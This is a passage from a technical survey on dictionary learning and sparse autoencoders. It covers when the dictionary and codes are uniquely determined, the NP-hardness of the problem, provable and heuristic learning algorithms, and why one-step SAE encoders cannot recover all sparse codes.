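These counts are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. They are large because they rule out every coincidence, including ones that random data would almost never produce. In simulations with small sets of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the subspace-matching argument almost always succeeds with a small fraction of the activations their theorem assumes. Gleichman and Eldar (2010), in *Blind Compressed Sensing*, note that Aharon and colleagues also needed far fewer in practice.

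Stronger assumptions also reduce the number of activations proven to be enough. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) assumes a square, invertible dictionary (m = d), no noise, and codes whose entries are independent and random. Under these assumptions, order m log m activations determine the dictionary with high probability. For m = 4,096, that is about 34,000 times an unspecified constant.

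Their proof looks at the rows of the code matrix instead of its columns. The model is X = DZ, where the columns of X are the activations and the columns of Z are their codes. Row j of Z lists how much of atom j each activation contains, and most of its entries are zero. Because D is invertible, the rows of X span the same space as the rows of Z. Different atoms are active in different activations, so adding a multiple of one row of Z to another usually produces a row with more non-zero entries. The rows of Z are therefore the sparsest vectors in the row space of X, which we can compute from X alone.

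This argument fails for an overcomplete dictionary. X has only d rows, so their span has at most d dimensions and cannot contain all m rows of Z. The result is encouraging for random codes but does not apply to superposition.

The same limit applies to Cohen and Gillis, who removed the randomness but kept the square dictionary. For every atom, they require a certain number of activations that do not use it:

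⌊m(m − 2)/(m − k)⌋ + 1

Any m − 1 of these activations must be linearly independent. For m = 16 and k = 8, the formula gives 29 activations per atom. Each activation leaves out eight atoms and therefore counts towards eight of these groups, so the minimum total is 58. The earlier count, (k + 1)(m choose k), is 115,830.

For very sparse codes, however, their condition can be impossible to meet. With m = 16 and k = 3, the formula requires 18 activations without a given atom, any 15 of them linearly independent. If one of the other 15 atoms appeared in only three of the 18, the remaining 15 activations would use just 14 atoms and could not be linearly independent. So each of the 15 atoms must appear at least four times, which makes at least 60 appearances, but 18 codes with three active atoms each have only 54. SAE codes are much sparser than this, so the theorem is of little use for them even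 if D is square.

For overcomplete dictionaries, Sun and Huang choose the exact factorisation X = DZ that minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm of the codes plus a term for the volume of the dictionary, ½ log det(DDᵀ). They prove that this choice recovers the true dictionary if the codes are varied enough. Codes with uniformly random supports and Gaussian coefficients meet this condition with high probability once the number of samples N reaches order (m²/d) log(m²/d). For the 4,096 atoms and 512 dimensions of the Anthropic study, that is about 340,000 samples with the constant set to one.

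The constant hides a good deal, though. The bound on the probability of failure in their theorem is

4 exp( (m/2) log(m²/d) − N k²d/m³ )

With k = 40, it falls below 1 only when N exceeds about 1.8 billion. That is still within reach of the larger SAE training runs, and about 90 orders of magnitude below the counts in the table. The guarantee does not directly apply to SAEs, because they minimise a different loss and do not reconstruct activations exactly. Sun and Huang also describe their problem as NP-hard and say that no known algorithm is certain to find the best solution.

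Under their theorem, the data can determine D without determining the codes. Recovering the codes also requires ℓ1 minimisation to work for the true dictionary, as in compressed sensing.

### How few activations are too few

Any method needs enough data for every atom to be active in at least one activation, because otherwise the data contain no information about that atom. If each of the m atoms is active with probability k/m, this takes about (m/k) log m activations, as in the coupon collector problem. For m = 4,096 and k = 40, that is about 850 activations. Features of a language model differ greatly in how often they occur, and this limit depends mostly on the rarest ones. A feature active once in a billion activations would appear about eight times in a data set of 8 billion.

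Noise raises the requirement, because each atom has to appear often enough for the noise to average out. Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, studied the best worst-case error that any method can achieve, however much computation it uses. For k-sparse codes with random supports and a dictionary that satisfies the restricted isometry property, they proved that the squared error, summed over all atoms, is at least of order

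m² / (N · SNR)

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the average squared length of Dz divided by the average squared length of the noise. This bound applies once N is reasonably large.

The m² comes from counting unknowns and observations. The dictionary has about md unknown entries, and each atom is present in a fraction k/m of the N activations, so each entry is estimated from Nk/m useful observations. With noise variance σ² and coefficient variance s², the total squared error is about md · σ²m/(Nks²). Since the SNR is about ks²/(dσ²), this is about m²/(N · SNR). So at a fixed SNR, N has to grow like m² to keep the total error constant, or like m to keep the average error per atom constant.

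With the constants from the proof, the bound is much weaker than it appears from the formula. For 4,096 atoms, 512 dimensions and an SNR of 1, an average squared error of 0.01 per atom requires at least 256 activations. Part of the reason is that the estimator in the proof is given the true codes, so the bound applies even to ordinary regression with known codes and doesn't include the extra data needed to infer them.

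Jung and colleagues also describe a simple method whose error matches the order of their lower bound in some regimes. It applies when D is square and known to be close to the identity matrix, and the non-zero coefficients are all 1 or −1. For an unknown overcomplete dictionary with very sparse codes, a gap remains between the few hundred activations this bound requires and the 10⁹⁸ that are guaranteed to be enough without a probabilistic model of the supports.

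### When one knows the measurement matrix but not the basis

Blind compressed sensing, as Gleichman and Eldar call it, is a problem between compressed sensing and dictionary learning. Each signal y has m entries and is sparse in some basis P, so y = Pz for a sparse z. We measure only d numbers, x = Ay, using a known matrix A. Ordinary compressed sensing assumes that P is also known, but here the goal is to recover the signals y without knowing P.

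Dictionary learning can determine the product AP but not P. Since x = (AP)z, one can treat D = AP as an unknown dictionary, and the uniqueness theorems show that enough varied data determine D and the codes. But A has fewer rows than columns, so it sends some directions to zero, and D contains no information about the components of P's columns along those directions.

Gleichman and Eldar prove this by constructing a second basis. They split each column of P into a part that A sends to zero and a part perpendicular to it, then flip the sign of the first part. The resulting matrix P′ is still a basis, and AP′ = AP. For example, if A keeps only the first two of three coordinates, P′ is P with the sign of the third coordinate flipped. The signals Pz and P′z differ, but both bases give the same measurements from the same codes, so neither more data nor sparser codes can distinguish them.

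Some restriction on P is therefore unavoidable. Gleichman and Eldar give three that can make the signals unique:

- P belongs to a known, finite list of bases.
- Each column of P is a sparse combination of columns from a known dictionary.
- P is orthogonal and consists of separate blocks along its diagonal.

Under either of the first two restrictions, a single signal can be enough if A meets suitable conditions. A test of the finite list used five bases and 100 signals of length 64, each with up to six active coefficients, and took 32 random measurements of each signal. Without noise, the method recovered every signal. With noise at a tenth of the signal's power, it chose the wrong basis for 12% of the signals, but a majority vote over all the signals still identified the right one. *Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2011) instead relaxes the setting by measuring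 different signals with different known matrices, and it requires the dictionary to have a block structure.

Hillar and Sommer describe an example with natural images in which compression preserves the codes but not the dictionary. Dictionary learning on full image patches is known to produce Gabor functions, small striped patterns that resemble edges. In this experiment, a random matrix A compressed each patch of 16 by 16 pixels to half its length, and the learning algorithm received only the compressed versions.

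The learned atoms looked like random noise, but when the researchers correlated each learned coefficient with the original, uncompressed patches, the familiar Gabor functions appeared. The algorithm had learned the compressed dictionary AP instead of P, with essentially the same codes as learning on full patches produces. The uniqueness theorem predicts this if AP satisfies the spark condition. The experiment establishes that the two kinds of learning agree on the codes, but it can't establish that the Gabor functions are the true causes of the images, since nobody knows the true dictionary for natural images.

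Recovering the Gabor functions required access to the original patches, which the compressed data do not contain. Hillar and Sommer conclude that success should not be judged only by whether the learned atoms have visible structure, because an atom can look meaningless while its coefficients track a real component of the data.

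## Can an algorithm find the dictionary and the codes together?

The uniqueness theorems show that only one dictionary fits suitable data, but they give no practical way to compute it. Checking a candidate dictionary D and a full set of codes Z is quick, since it only takes multiplying the two matrices, comparing the product with the activations and counting the non-zero coefficients. Finding D and Z is much harder, and the most widely used methods are not guaranteed to succeed from an arbitrary starting point.

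### Why the joint problem is hard

The loss of classical dictionary learning is convex in the codes when the dictionary D is fixed, so any local minimum is also a global one, and FISTA approaches it. The loss is also convex in D when the codes are fixed, but it is not convex in D and the codes together.

An example with two atoms shows that the objective, squared error plus an ℓ1 penalty, is not convex in the dictionary and codes together. Let a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), and take the single activation x = (1, 0) with code (1, 0). The reconstruction is exact, and it stays exact if we swap the two atoms and their coefficients. Halfway between these two solutions, both atoms are (0.5, 0.5) and both coefficients are 0.5, so the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5) and the squared error is 0.5. The ℓ1 norm of the code is 1 at all three points, so the objective is higher at the midpoint than at either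 end, which is impossible for a convex function.

A problem with 4,096 atoms has more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ equally good solutions that differ only in the order of the atoms. The loss rises between them, and a method that only lowers the loss can stop at a dictionary that is not a reordering of the true one.

A wide enough dictionary removes the difficulty of finding the dictionary and codes together, but not in a useful way. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, rewrites the search as a convex problem when there are at least N(N + 1)/2 atoms for N activations, which is about 5 × 10¹¹ atoms for a million activations. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, notes that the task is already trivial with N atoms, since each activation can be its own atom with a 1-sparse code.

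For fewer atoms, Tillmann proved that finding the sparsest exact factorisation X = DZ is NP-hard. His proof starts from matrix sparsification, which was already known to be hard. In that problem, we are given a matrix X and must find an invertible matrix B such that BX has as few non-zero entries as possible. If D and Z solve the dictionary learning problem for X with a square D, then B = D⁻¹ solves the sparsification problem, because D⁻¹X = Z. A fast algorithm for dictionary learning would therefore give a fast algorithm for matrix sparsification.

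The proof uses only square dictionaries. If we knew a square, invertible D, we could compute every code with one matrix multiplication, z = D⁻¹x. The hardness here therefore comes entirely from not knowing the dictionary, not from the separate problem of finding the sparsest code in a known overcomplete dictionary. Finding an approximate answer is also hard in the worst case. Tillmann shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of 2^((log d)^(1−ε)) of the smallest number of non-zero coefficients, for any ε > 0. This factor grows faster than any power of log d.

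These results are for worst-case data. The problem can be much easier when the activations come from a well-behaved dictionary and random sparse codes, and every positive result below relies on assumptions of this kind.

### Alternating between the codes and the dictionary

The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced the standard approach in 1996, in work on how the visual cortex might represent images. They minimised reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty by local search on image patches, and obtained atoms that resemble the striped filters found in the visual cortex. Later methods follow the same scheme:

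1. Choose a starting dictionary.
2. Hold D fixed and compute a sparse code for every activation, for example with OMP or ℓ1 minimisation.
3. Hold the codes fixed and change D to reduce the reconstruction error.
4. Rescale the atoms to length 1 and return to step 2, until the loss stops falling.

The methods differ mainly in step 3. Olshausen and Field's approach takes a gradient step,

D ← D + η Σᵢ (xᵢ − Dzᵢ)zᵢᵀ

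which adds to each atom the unexplained part of the activations that use it, weighted by their coefficients. The method of optimal directions (MOD) instead jumps to the least-squares solution XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹, the same formula that solves the problem with known codes.

K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, updates one atom at a time. For atom j, it selects the activations whose codes use that atom and subtracts the contribution of every other atom from each. It then replaces atom j with the direction that captures the most squared length across these remainders (their leading singular vector) and updates its coefficients to match. Later atom updates in the same pass use these new coefficients. If each code uses one atom with its coefficient fixed at 1, K-SVD reduces to k-means clustering, with the atoms as cluster centres.

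These methods often work well. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) reports that practitioners regard the problem as solved, and that the simple heuristics ran faster, needed less data and found better solutions than the provable algorithms of the time. Proving anything about these heuristics is difficult because the first guess may be far from the true dictionary. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) explains that ℓ1 minimisation can behave erratically with such a guess, and that the search can also end at a dictionary whose atoms overlap too much for sparse recovery.

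### How errors in the codes reach the dictionary

Suppose that the activations are exactly X = DZ and that step 2 returns codes Z′ instead of Z. The least-squares update then gives

D′ = XZ′ᵀ(Z′Z′ᵀ)⁻¹ = D · ZZ′ᵀ(Z′Z′ᵀ)⁻¹ = DM

where M = ZZ′ᵀ(Z′Z′ᵀ)⁻¹ is an m-by-m matrix. Column j of D′ is the sum of all the true atoms, each weighted by its entry in column j of M. If Z′ = Z, then M is the identity and the update returns the true dictionary in one step. Otherwise the learned atoms are generally mixtures.

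Entry (i, j) of M is a regression coefficient, the average amount by which the true coefficient of atom i rises when the estimated coefficient of atom j rises by one and the other estimates stay the same. If the errors in the codes are independent of the true codes and equally large for every atom, and the true codes of different atoms are uncorrelated, then M is close to a multiple of the identity. The atoms shrink, and rescaling them to length 1 corrects this. Errors that depend on which other atoms are present do not average out, and overlapping atoms cause such errors. If a₂ and a₃ have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the coding step tends to activate a₂ when only a₃ is present, the new a₂ will contain some of a₃.

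In a small example, the true atoms are a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), and the coding step misses a₂ in the second of three activations.

| Activation | True code | Estimated code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The estimated coefficient of a₁ is 1 in two activations, and a₂ is truly present in one of them. So the update turns a₁ into a₁ + 0.5a₂ = (1, 0.5), or (0.894, 0.447) after rescaling, and leaves a₂ unchanged.

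More rounds do not correct the mistake. If each code may use only one atom, the first atom drifts further and settles at (0.851, 0.526). The total squared error there is 0.38, compared with 1 for the true atoms, so the learned dictionary fits better than the true one under this limit. If each code may use two atoms, the wrong dictionary reproduces all three activations exactly, and the update leaves it unchanged, as the least-squares update does whenever DZ′ = X for the current D.

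Arora, Ge and Moitra describe K-SVD and MOD as having a "cyclic dependence", since one could solve for the codes given the dictionary D, or for D given the codes. Compressed sensing has no such loop because every activation is solved with the same known D, so an error in one code doesn't affect the others. In dictionary learning, an error in one code also changes an atom, which then affects the codes of every activation that uses that atom in the next round.

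### Local minima near the true dictionary

Several theorems show that the true dictionary is a local minimum of the loss. This partly supports the idea that the alternation fails only when it starts in the wrong place.

The argument is easiest for two orthogonal atoms, exact reconstruction and the ℓ1 norm. Tilt a₁ slightly towards a₂, so that it becomes a₁ + ta₂ for a small t. To reproduce x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ exactly, the coefficient of a₂ has to change from z₂ to z₂ − tz₁. The effect on the ℓ1 norm depends on whether a₂ was active:

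- Where a₁ is active without a₂, a zero coefficient becomes non-zero, and the norm rises by |t||z₁|.
- Where both are active, the norm changes by −t·z₁·sign(z₂), which can be a rise or a fall.

Tilting a₁ in either direction therefore raises the loss if the total of |z₁| over samples that use a₁ without a₂ exceeds the absolute value of the total of z₁·sign(z₂) over samples that use both. If the signs are random, the second total is close to zero and the condition holds easily. If all the coefficients are positive, the total of z₁ must be larger over the samples without a₂ than over those with it. If the two atoms always appear together, the condition fails and the true dictionary is not even a local minimum.

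Gribonval and Schnass derived conditions of this type in 2010 for square dictionaries. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach later proved that, for random sparse codes, a local minimum lies near the true dictionary with high probability, even if the dictionary is overcomplete and the data are noisy. According to Sun and Huang, most uniqueness results for the ℓ1 formulation are local in this sense. These results typically need only about m log m activations.

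A local minimum near the true dictionary helps a search that starts near that minimum, but the theorems do not rule out other minima. Dorrell's conditions, which adapt those of Gribonval and Schnass to non-negative codes, hold at every local optimum, including a wrong dictionary at which training has converged.

Arora and colleagues (2015) give one answer to how near the starting dictionary must be to the true one. They compare the alternation with gradient descent on the reconstruction error under the true codes, which is convex in D but can't be computed because those codes are unknown. The algorithm uses estimated codes instead. If these are good enough, each step still points roughly towards the true atoms, and the distance to each atom shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor set by the systematic error in the codes.

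Their theorem requires each atom to start within order 1/log d of its true position, and the number of atoms to be at most a constant multiple of d. Their basic update rule leaves an error of order √(k/d), which a modified rule makes negligible. With every constant set to one, d = 4,096 and k = 7, the atoms have to start within 0.12 of their true positions, and the basic rule brings them to within about 0.04. A random unit vector is about 1.4 away from any given atom. *Imaging with super-resolution in changing random media* (2025) still lists the need for a good starting point as an important practical limitation for general dictionaries.

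### How pairs of activations reveal an atom

Arora, Ge and Moitra showed how to get such a starting point without guessing D. Their method first identifies which activations share an atom, then computes the atoms.

It relies on the inner product of two activations x = Dz and x′ = Dz′:

⟨x, x′⟩ = Σₚ Σ_q ⟨aₚ, a_q⟩ zₚz′_q

Suppose each non-zero coefficient is randomly 1 or −1. If the two activations share exactly one atom, that atom contributes 1 or −1 to their inner product. The other terms, up to k² of them, come from pairs of different atoms, and each is at most the mutual coherence μ in absolute value. Their random signs make them partly cancel, so their sum is typically of order kμ instead of k²μ. If this sum is well below 1/2, an inner product above 1/2 in absolute value indicates a shared atom.

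The next table shows how quickly this fails as the codes become denser. The figures are for atoms in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, where a typical cosine similarity is 1/64.

| Active atoms k | Typical interference | Pairs with no shared atom that still exceed 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.11 | 5 in a million |
| 20 | 0.31 | 11% |
| 40 | 0.63 | 42% |

When k is small enough, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

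1. Join two activations by an edge if their inner product exceeds 1/2 in absolute value. Each edge then means that the two share at least one atom.
2. Choose an edge (u, v) at random. For every other activation w, count the activations that are joined to all three of u, v and w. If the count is high, put w in a group with u and v.
3. Repeat for about m log² m random edges, and discard any group whose starting pair also lies in a strictly smaller group.
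4. Compute one atom from each remaining group.

Step 2 is necessary because an activation contains k atoms and so belongs to k groups at once. If u is joined to both v and w, it may share one atom with v and a different one with w. Counting the common neighbours of u, v and w shows whether all three share an atom. If they all contain atom i, most activations that contain atom i are joined to all three, so at least a fraction k/(2m) of the data are common neighbours. If the three have no atom in common, a common neighbour has to share at least two different atoms with them, which is much rarer. With m = 4,096, k = 7 and a million activations, the first case gives at least 850 common neighbours and the second at most about 190 on average. This gap disappears if k grows faster than about m^(2/5), although counting with larger groups than triples extends the limit almost to √m.

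Step 3 discards groups to deal with pairs that share two atoms. The group from such a pair contains the activations of both atoms, and it strictly contains the group of either atom alone.

Once a group contains exactly the activations that use atom i, the algorithm can recover the atom simply by averaging the members whose coefficients for it have the same sign. If two members share only atom i, the sign of their inner product shows whether those coefficients have the same sign. In the average, the other atoms appear with random signs and largely cancel, leaving aᵢ. In the example, a group has about 1,700 members, half of them have the same sign, and their average is about 0.08 away from the true atom. An alternating method can then refine this estimate.

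A second version takes the leading singular vector of the group. K-SVD does something very similar, but it forms its groups using its current guess of the dictionary, so a bad guess gives bad groups.

The proof assumes random signs, but SAE codes are never negative. Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, mention subtracting one activation from another as a simple remedy. The difference is a combination of the same atoms with coefficients symmetric around zero, but it can have up to 2k active atoms, which halves the already small k that the proof allows. The proof also assumes that atoms appear together at most a constant factor more often than independent atoms would. Features of language often violate this because words and topics come in clusters.

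### How sparse the codes have to be

Several other algorithms have guarantees for different kinds of dictionary. Spielman and colleagues turned their uniqueness argument for square dictionaries into a linear programming algorithm. At about the same time as Arora, Ge and Moitra, Agarwal and colleagues developed a similar clustering method, and they also analysed alternating minimisation started close to the true dictionary. Barak, Kelner and Steurer used the sum-of-squares method, which replaces a non-convex problem with a series of increasingly large convex ones. For square dictionaries, Sun, Qu and Wright proved that a descent method on a different non-convex objective succeeds from any starting point.

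The sparsity limits in the table leave out constants and assume that the mutual coherence is about 1/√d where it matters.

| Algorithm | Dictionary | Permitted k | Activations | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | square | √d | about d², or d log d in a modified version | none needed |
| Agarwal and colleagues | overcomplete | d^(1/4) or d^(1/6), depending on the model | at least m² | close estimate, which they can compute in special cases |
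| Arora, Ge and Moitra | overcomplete | smaller of √d/log d and m^(2/5) | (m²/k² + mk²) log m | none needed |
| Arora and colleagues (2015) | up to a constant times d atoms | √d/log d | about mk per step | within 1/log d, which a separate first stage supplies |
| Barak, Kelner and Steurer | overcomplete | d^(1−γ) for any γ > 0 | a power of m with an unspecified exponent | none needed |
| Sun, Qu and Wright | square | proportional to d | more than d⁸ | any |
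| Novikov and White | overcomplete by at least a factor of order log² d | d/log⁶ d | about d⁴ | none needed |

The first row illustrates the difference between uniqueness and computation. Order d log d activations determine a square dictionary under the assumptions of Spielman and colleagues, but their algorithm needs nearly d² activations to find it. *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016) proved this and showed that a slight modification reduces the number to order d log d.

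The limit near √d comes from coherence, as does the bound for a known dictionary, k < ½(1 + 1/μ). Arora, Ge and Moitra require k to be at most a constant times 1/(μ log d). So among coherence-based guarantees, not knowing the dictionary lowers the limit on k by only a logarithmic factor.

Compressed sensing has stronger guarantees than the coherence bound. For a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the coherence bound allows up to 32 active atoms. If the dictionary is known and Gaussian, ℓ1 minimisation recovers typical codes with up to about 370. Arora, Ge and Moitra's condition for learning the dictionary allows about 7 if we set its constant to one. Their guarantee then requires around 3 × 10¹¹ samples, about 35 times the 8 billion activations in Anthropic's one-layer study.

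The square root is not a proven barrier. Algorithms have passed it in several ways, each at a price:

- The method of Barak, Kelner and Steurer handles nearly linear sparsity, but its running time grows so fast with the required accuracy that an error of 1/k per atom takes exponential time.
- Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues (2014), in *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning*, reach d divided by a power of log d, in quasi-polynomial time.
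- *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (2018) reaches about d^(2/3) in polynomial time if the supports are random. If an adversary adds activations with supports of its own choosing to the random ones, the limit falls back to about √d.

Among polynomial-time methods that learn overcomplete dictionaries with an error that vanishes as the data grow, Novikov and White's allows the largest k. A single inner product between activations is unreliable when k exceeds √d, so they pool many of them. For a chosen activation x, they weight every other activation by its squared inner product with x and compute the covariance of the weighted data. Activations that share atoms with x get slightly more weight on average, so the covariance is slightly larger along the atoms of x. They then remove the ordinary covariance of the data, and the k leading eigenvectors of what remains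 span approximately the same subspace as those atoms. Intersecting the subspaces of several activations isolates single atoms, as in the proof of the uniqueness theorem.

The logarithms matter at realistic sizes. If the constants are one, d/log⁶ d is about 0.01 for d = 4,096, which is less than one active atom. It exceeds √d/log d only when d is above roughly 3 × 10¹⁵. The algorithm may well work on ordinary data, but its guarantee does not cover activations of the size used in language models.

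### Starting from a random direction

People who train dictionaries usually start from random atoms, and until recently the guarantees for practical alternating methods did not cover this at all. Christie, Moscoso and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Atom Refinement*, analyse a simplified method that does start at random and finds one atom at a time:

1. Draw a random unit vector v.
2. Select the N/m activations that have the largest inner product with v.
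3. Average them, rescale the average to length 1, and use it as the new v.
4. Repeat until v stops changing.

A random v overlaps slightly more with one atom than with the rest. Activations that contain this atom are over-represented in the selection, so the average of the selected activations overlaps with it even more. Christie and colleagues proved that the order of the atoms by overlap stays the same from one step to the next while the leading atom's advantage grows, and that for large m, with high probability, every selected activation contains the leading atom after three steps. Independent runs find different atoms, and about m(log m + 3) runs, or 46,000 for m = 4,096, find all of them with a probability of at least 95%.

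The theorem covers only orthogonal atoms, coefficients of 0 or 1, and data in which every possible support occurs exactly once. The last condition cannot be met in practice for any large dictionary. In experiments, the method also worked when these conditions did not hold, finding all 300 atoms of random dictionaries in every trial at dimensions from 300 down to 30.

Christie and colleagues also compared their method with MOD on 25,000 activations, each built from five of 500 orthogonal atoms. All the methods started from the same random matrix. MOD with a full ISTA solution at every round failed completely, and its search never got near the true dictionary. That dictionary was a good solution. It passes the local test above by a wide margin, because any two atoms appear together in only about 1% of the activations that contain either.

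The same algorithm with one ISTA step per round recovered 85% to 95% of the atoms, and five restarts followed by clustering recovered all 500. A likely reason is that codes computed to convergence fit the data as closely as the current dictionary allows, even when that dictionary is wrong, which leaves little error for the dictionary update to correct. One ISTA step from zero multiplies the activation by Dᵀ and applies a threshold, which is also how an SAE encoder with tied weights computes its code. Once D is correct, this single step is enough to find the right support if the atoms are orthogonal, but generally not if the dictionary is overcomplete.

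## What does a sparse autoencoder lose by computing codes in one step?

Given a dictionary D and an activation x, there are two ways to find a code. Per-input inference solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation, as ISTA and matching pursuit do. Amortised inference trains a single function on many activations and then applies it to each new one, so most of the computation happens once, during training. An SAE encoder is a very simple function of this second kind.

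The amortisation gap measures what this simplicity costs. Write f for the encoder and ℓ(x, z) = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ for the loss of a code. With D fixed, the gap is the average over activations of

ℓ(x, f(x)) − min_z ℓ(x, z)

The loss from computing codes in one step is zero only if the encoder returns a best code for essentially every activation. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) traces the idea of this loss to a 2018 paper by Cremer and colleagues on variational autoencoders, networks that learn to generate data. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) applies the idea to sparse autoencoders.

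### Interference in the encoder's scores

Suppose that an SAE already has the true dictionary and uses its atoms as encoder weights. Before applying σ, the encoder computes a score for each atom (its pre-activation), which is the atom's inner product with x. Since x is the sum of the active atoms and every atom has length 1,

aᵢ · x = zᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} zⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ)

The first term is the true coefficient. The sum is interference from the other active atoms.

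Suppose a dictionary has a million atoms in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and 100 of them are active, each with coefficient 1. The inner product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/d, so the interference from the 100 active atoms has variance 100/4,096, or a standard deviation of about 0.16. Inactive atoms have scores around 0 and active atoms have scores around 1, both with this standard deviation.

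A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from the mean of either group. About one in 1,500 of the million inactive atoms exceeds it, so roughly 690 false atoms pass the threshold, in addition to the 100 true ones. Because every false atom overlaps with x, the decoder's output would be more than three times as long as x. Raising the threshold removes false atoms but also removes true ones.

| Threshold | False atoms that pass | True atoms missed, of 100 |
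|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 690 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 62 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 |

These figures treat the interference as Gaussian. Vompa tested that approximation with 40,000 trials per setting, and it came close to the measured failure rates when failures were rare.

A TopK encoder with k = 100 would do fairly well here, choosing about three wrong atoms, but equal coefficients make the task easy. An atom with a coefficient of 0.3 would exceed a threshold of 0.7 only about once in 200 times. Learned encoder weights would hardly help with this dictionary, because a million random atoms cover all directions almost evenly, so the best linear estimate of a coefficient uses weights nearly proportional to the atom itself.

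Per-input methods do better because they recompute the scores after accounting for the atoms they have found. Matching pursuit would start with an atom whose score is well above 1, almost certainly an active one, and subtract its contribution from x. Once it has removed 90 of the 100 active atoms, the interference from the remaining ten has a standard deviation of only 0.05. For problems of this size, ℓ1 minimisation also recovers typical codes.

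### The rank argument

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) consider all codes with at most k active atoms, where k is at least 2. They assume that the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property (RIP) and has more atoms (m) than dimensions (d), with d at least k log(m/k). Under these conditions, they prove that no choice of weights lets an encoder made of a linear map and a ReLU recover all of the codes, although compressed sensing can.

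The proof uses the matrix G = WD, which turns a code into scores, since Wx = WDz = Gz. Entry Gᵢⱼ is how much one unit of atom j adds to the score of atom i.

1. W has only d columns, so the rank of G is at most d, which is less than m.
2. Activate atom j alone, with coefficient t. The encoder must output t for atom j, so Gⱼⱼ = 1. It must output 0 for every other atom i, so Gᵢⱼ ≤ 0.
3. Activate atoms i and j together, with coefficients t and s. The score of atom i is now t + sGᵢⱼ, and the output must still be t, so Gᵢⱼ = 0.
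4. This holds for every pair of atoms, so G is the identity matrix, which has rank m. That contradicts step 1.

Exact recovery requires m scores that each respond to one atom and no others, but d dimensions allow only d such scores. These steps do not use the RIP. The RIP ensures that a better method would succeed, so the failure is due to the encoder.

Step 3 needs two active atoms. With only one, an encoder can be exact even though the dictionary is overcomplete. For example, three atoms in the plane at 120° to each other can serve as their own encoder weights. An active atom lowers the other two scores by half its coefficient. If it is the only active atom, the ReLU sets those negative scores to zero, so the encoder recovers every non-negative 1-sparse code exactly. For the code (1, 1, 0), the scores are (0.5, 0.5, −1) and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right support but half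 the correct value for both coefficients.

O'Neill and colleagues prove the theorem for a ReLU encoder without biases and say that it also holds with them. A small change to the proof confirms this and extends the result to TopK and JumpReLU. If atoms i and j are both active and only the coefficient of j changes, the output for atom i must stay the same. For an active atom, ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU all output the score plus a constant bias, which cancels when we compare the outputs before and after the change. The score of atom i must therefore stay the same, so Gᵢⱼ = 0. If only the coefficient of i changes, its score must change by the same amount, so Gᵢᵢ = 1. Again G is the identity, which is impossible.

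TopK chooses its active atoms by comparing all the scores, which can give it a better support than a fixed threshold would. But correcting the interference in the scores it keeps would take a further step, such as the least-squares refit in OMP.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes only that the encoder gets at least one code wrong, not how many it gets wrong or by how much. In an appendix, O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier results on shallow autoencoders, some of which might seem to contradict it. Those results show that the encoder finds the right support with high probability, assuming that it starts near the true dictionary and that the codes come from a particular random distribution. They are consistent with the theorem because an encoder that fails on some codes may still succeed on most. O'Neill and colleagues also note that the argument does not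 apply to encoders with several steps or layers.

Suppose the example above had 40,960 dimensions instead of 4,096. The interference would have a standard deviation of 0.05, and a threshold of 0.5 would be ten standard deviations from both groups. The encoder would practically always find the right support, with coefficients off by about 0.05. The theorem would still apply, because there would still be more atoms than dimensions.

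Garg and colleagues' lower bound for linear read-outs is more informative about size. For codes of zeros and ones, it also holds when a one-step encoder only has to find the correct support. If adding a bias to a score and applying an increasing activation function separates the inputs that contain an atom from those that do not, a threshold on the score alone separates them too. But the bound is also a worst-case one, and the unfavourable codes it covers may be rare in practice.

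Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) used probability theory to derive a related limit in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. They assume that each atom is present or absent at random and that x contains Gaussian noise. The best possible answer is then the probability that atom i is present given x. They prove that no function of a single score can compute this probability if atom i overlaps with another atom without being parallel to it. The evidence for one atom depends on how well others explain the same part of x, so no fixed direction in x captures it. The result holds even when there are fewer atoms than dimensions, and it covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders with any bias. It does not cover TopK, where each output depends on all the scores.

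Dorrell notes that a standard SAE reaches the best codes when the optimal atoms are orthogonal, and in some slightly more general cases. For overcomplete dictionaries, then, how far its codes fall short of the best ones is largely an empirical question.

### Three experiments with a known truth

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 atoms, 8 dimensions and 3 active atoms per code. To score each method, they matched each true feature to a learned one and averaged the correlations. This mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect match and can be computed for either the codes or the dictionary.

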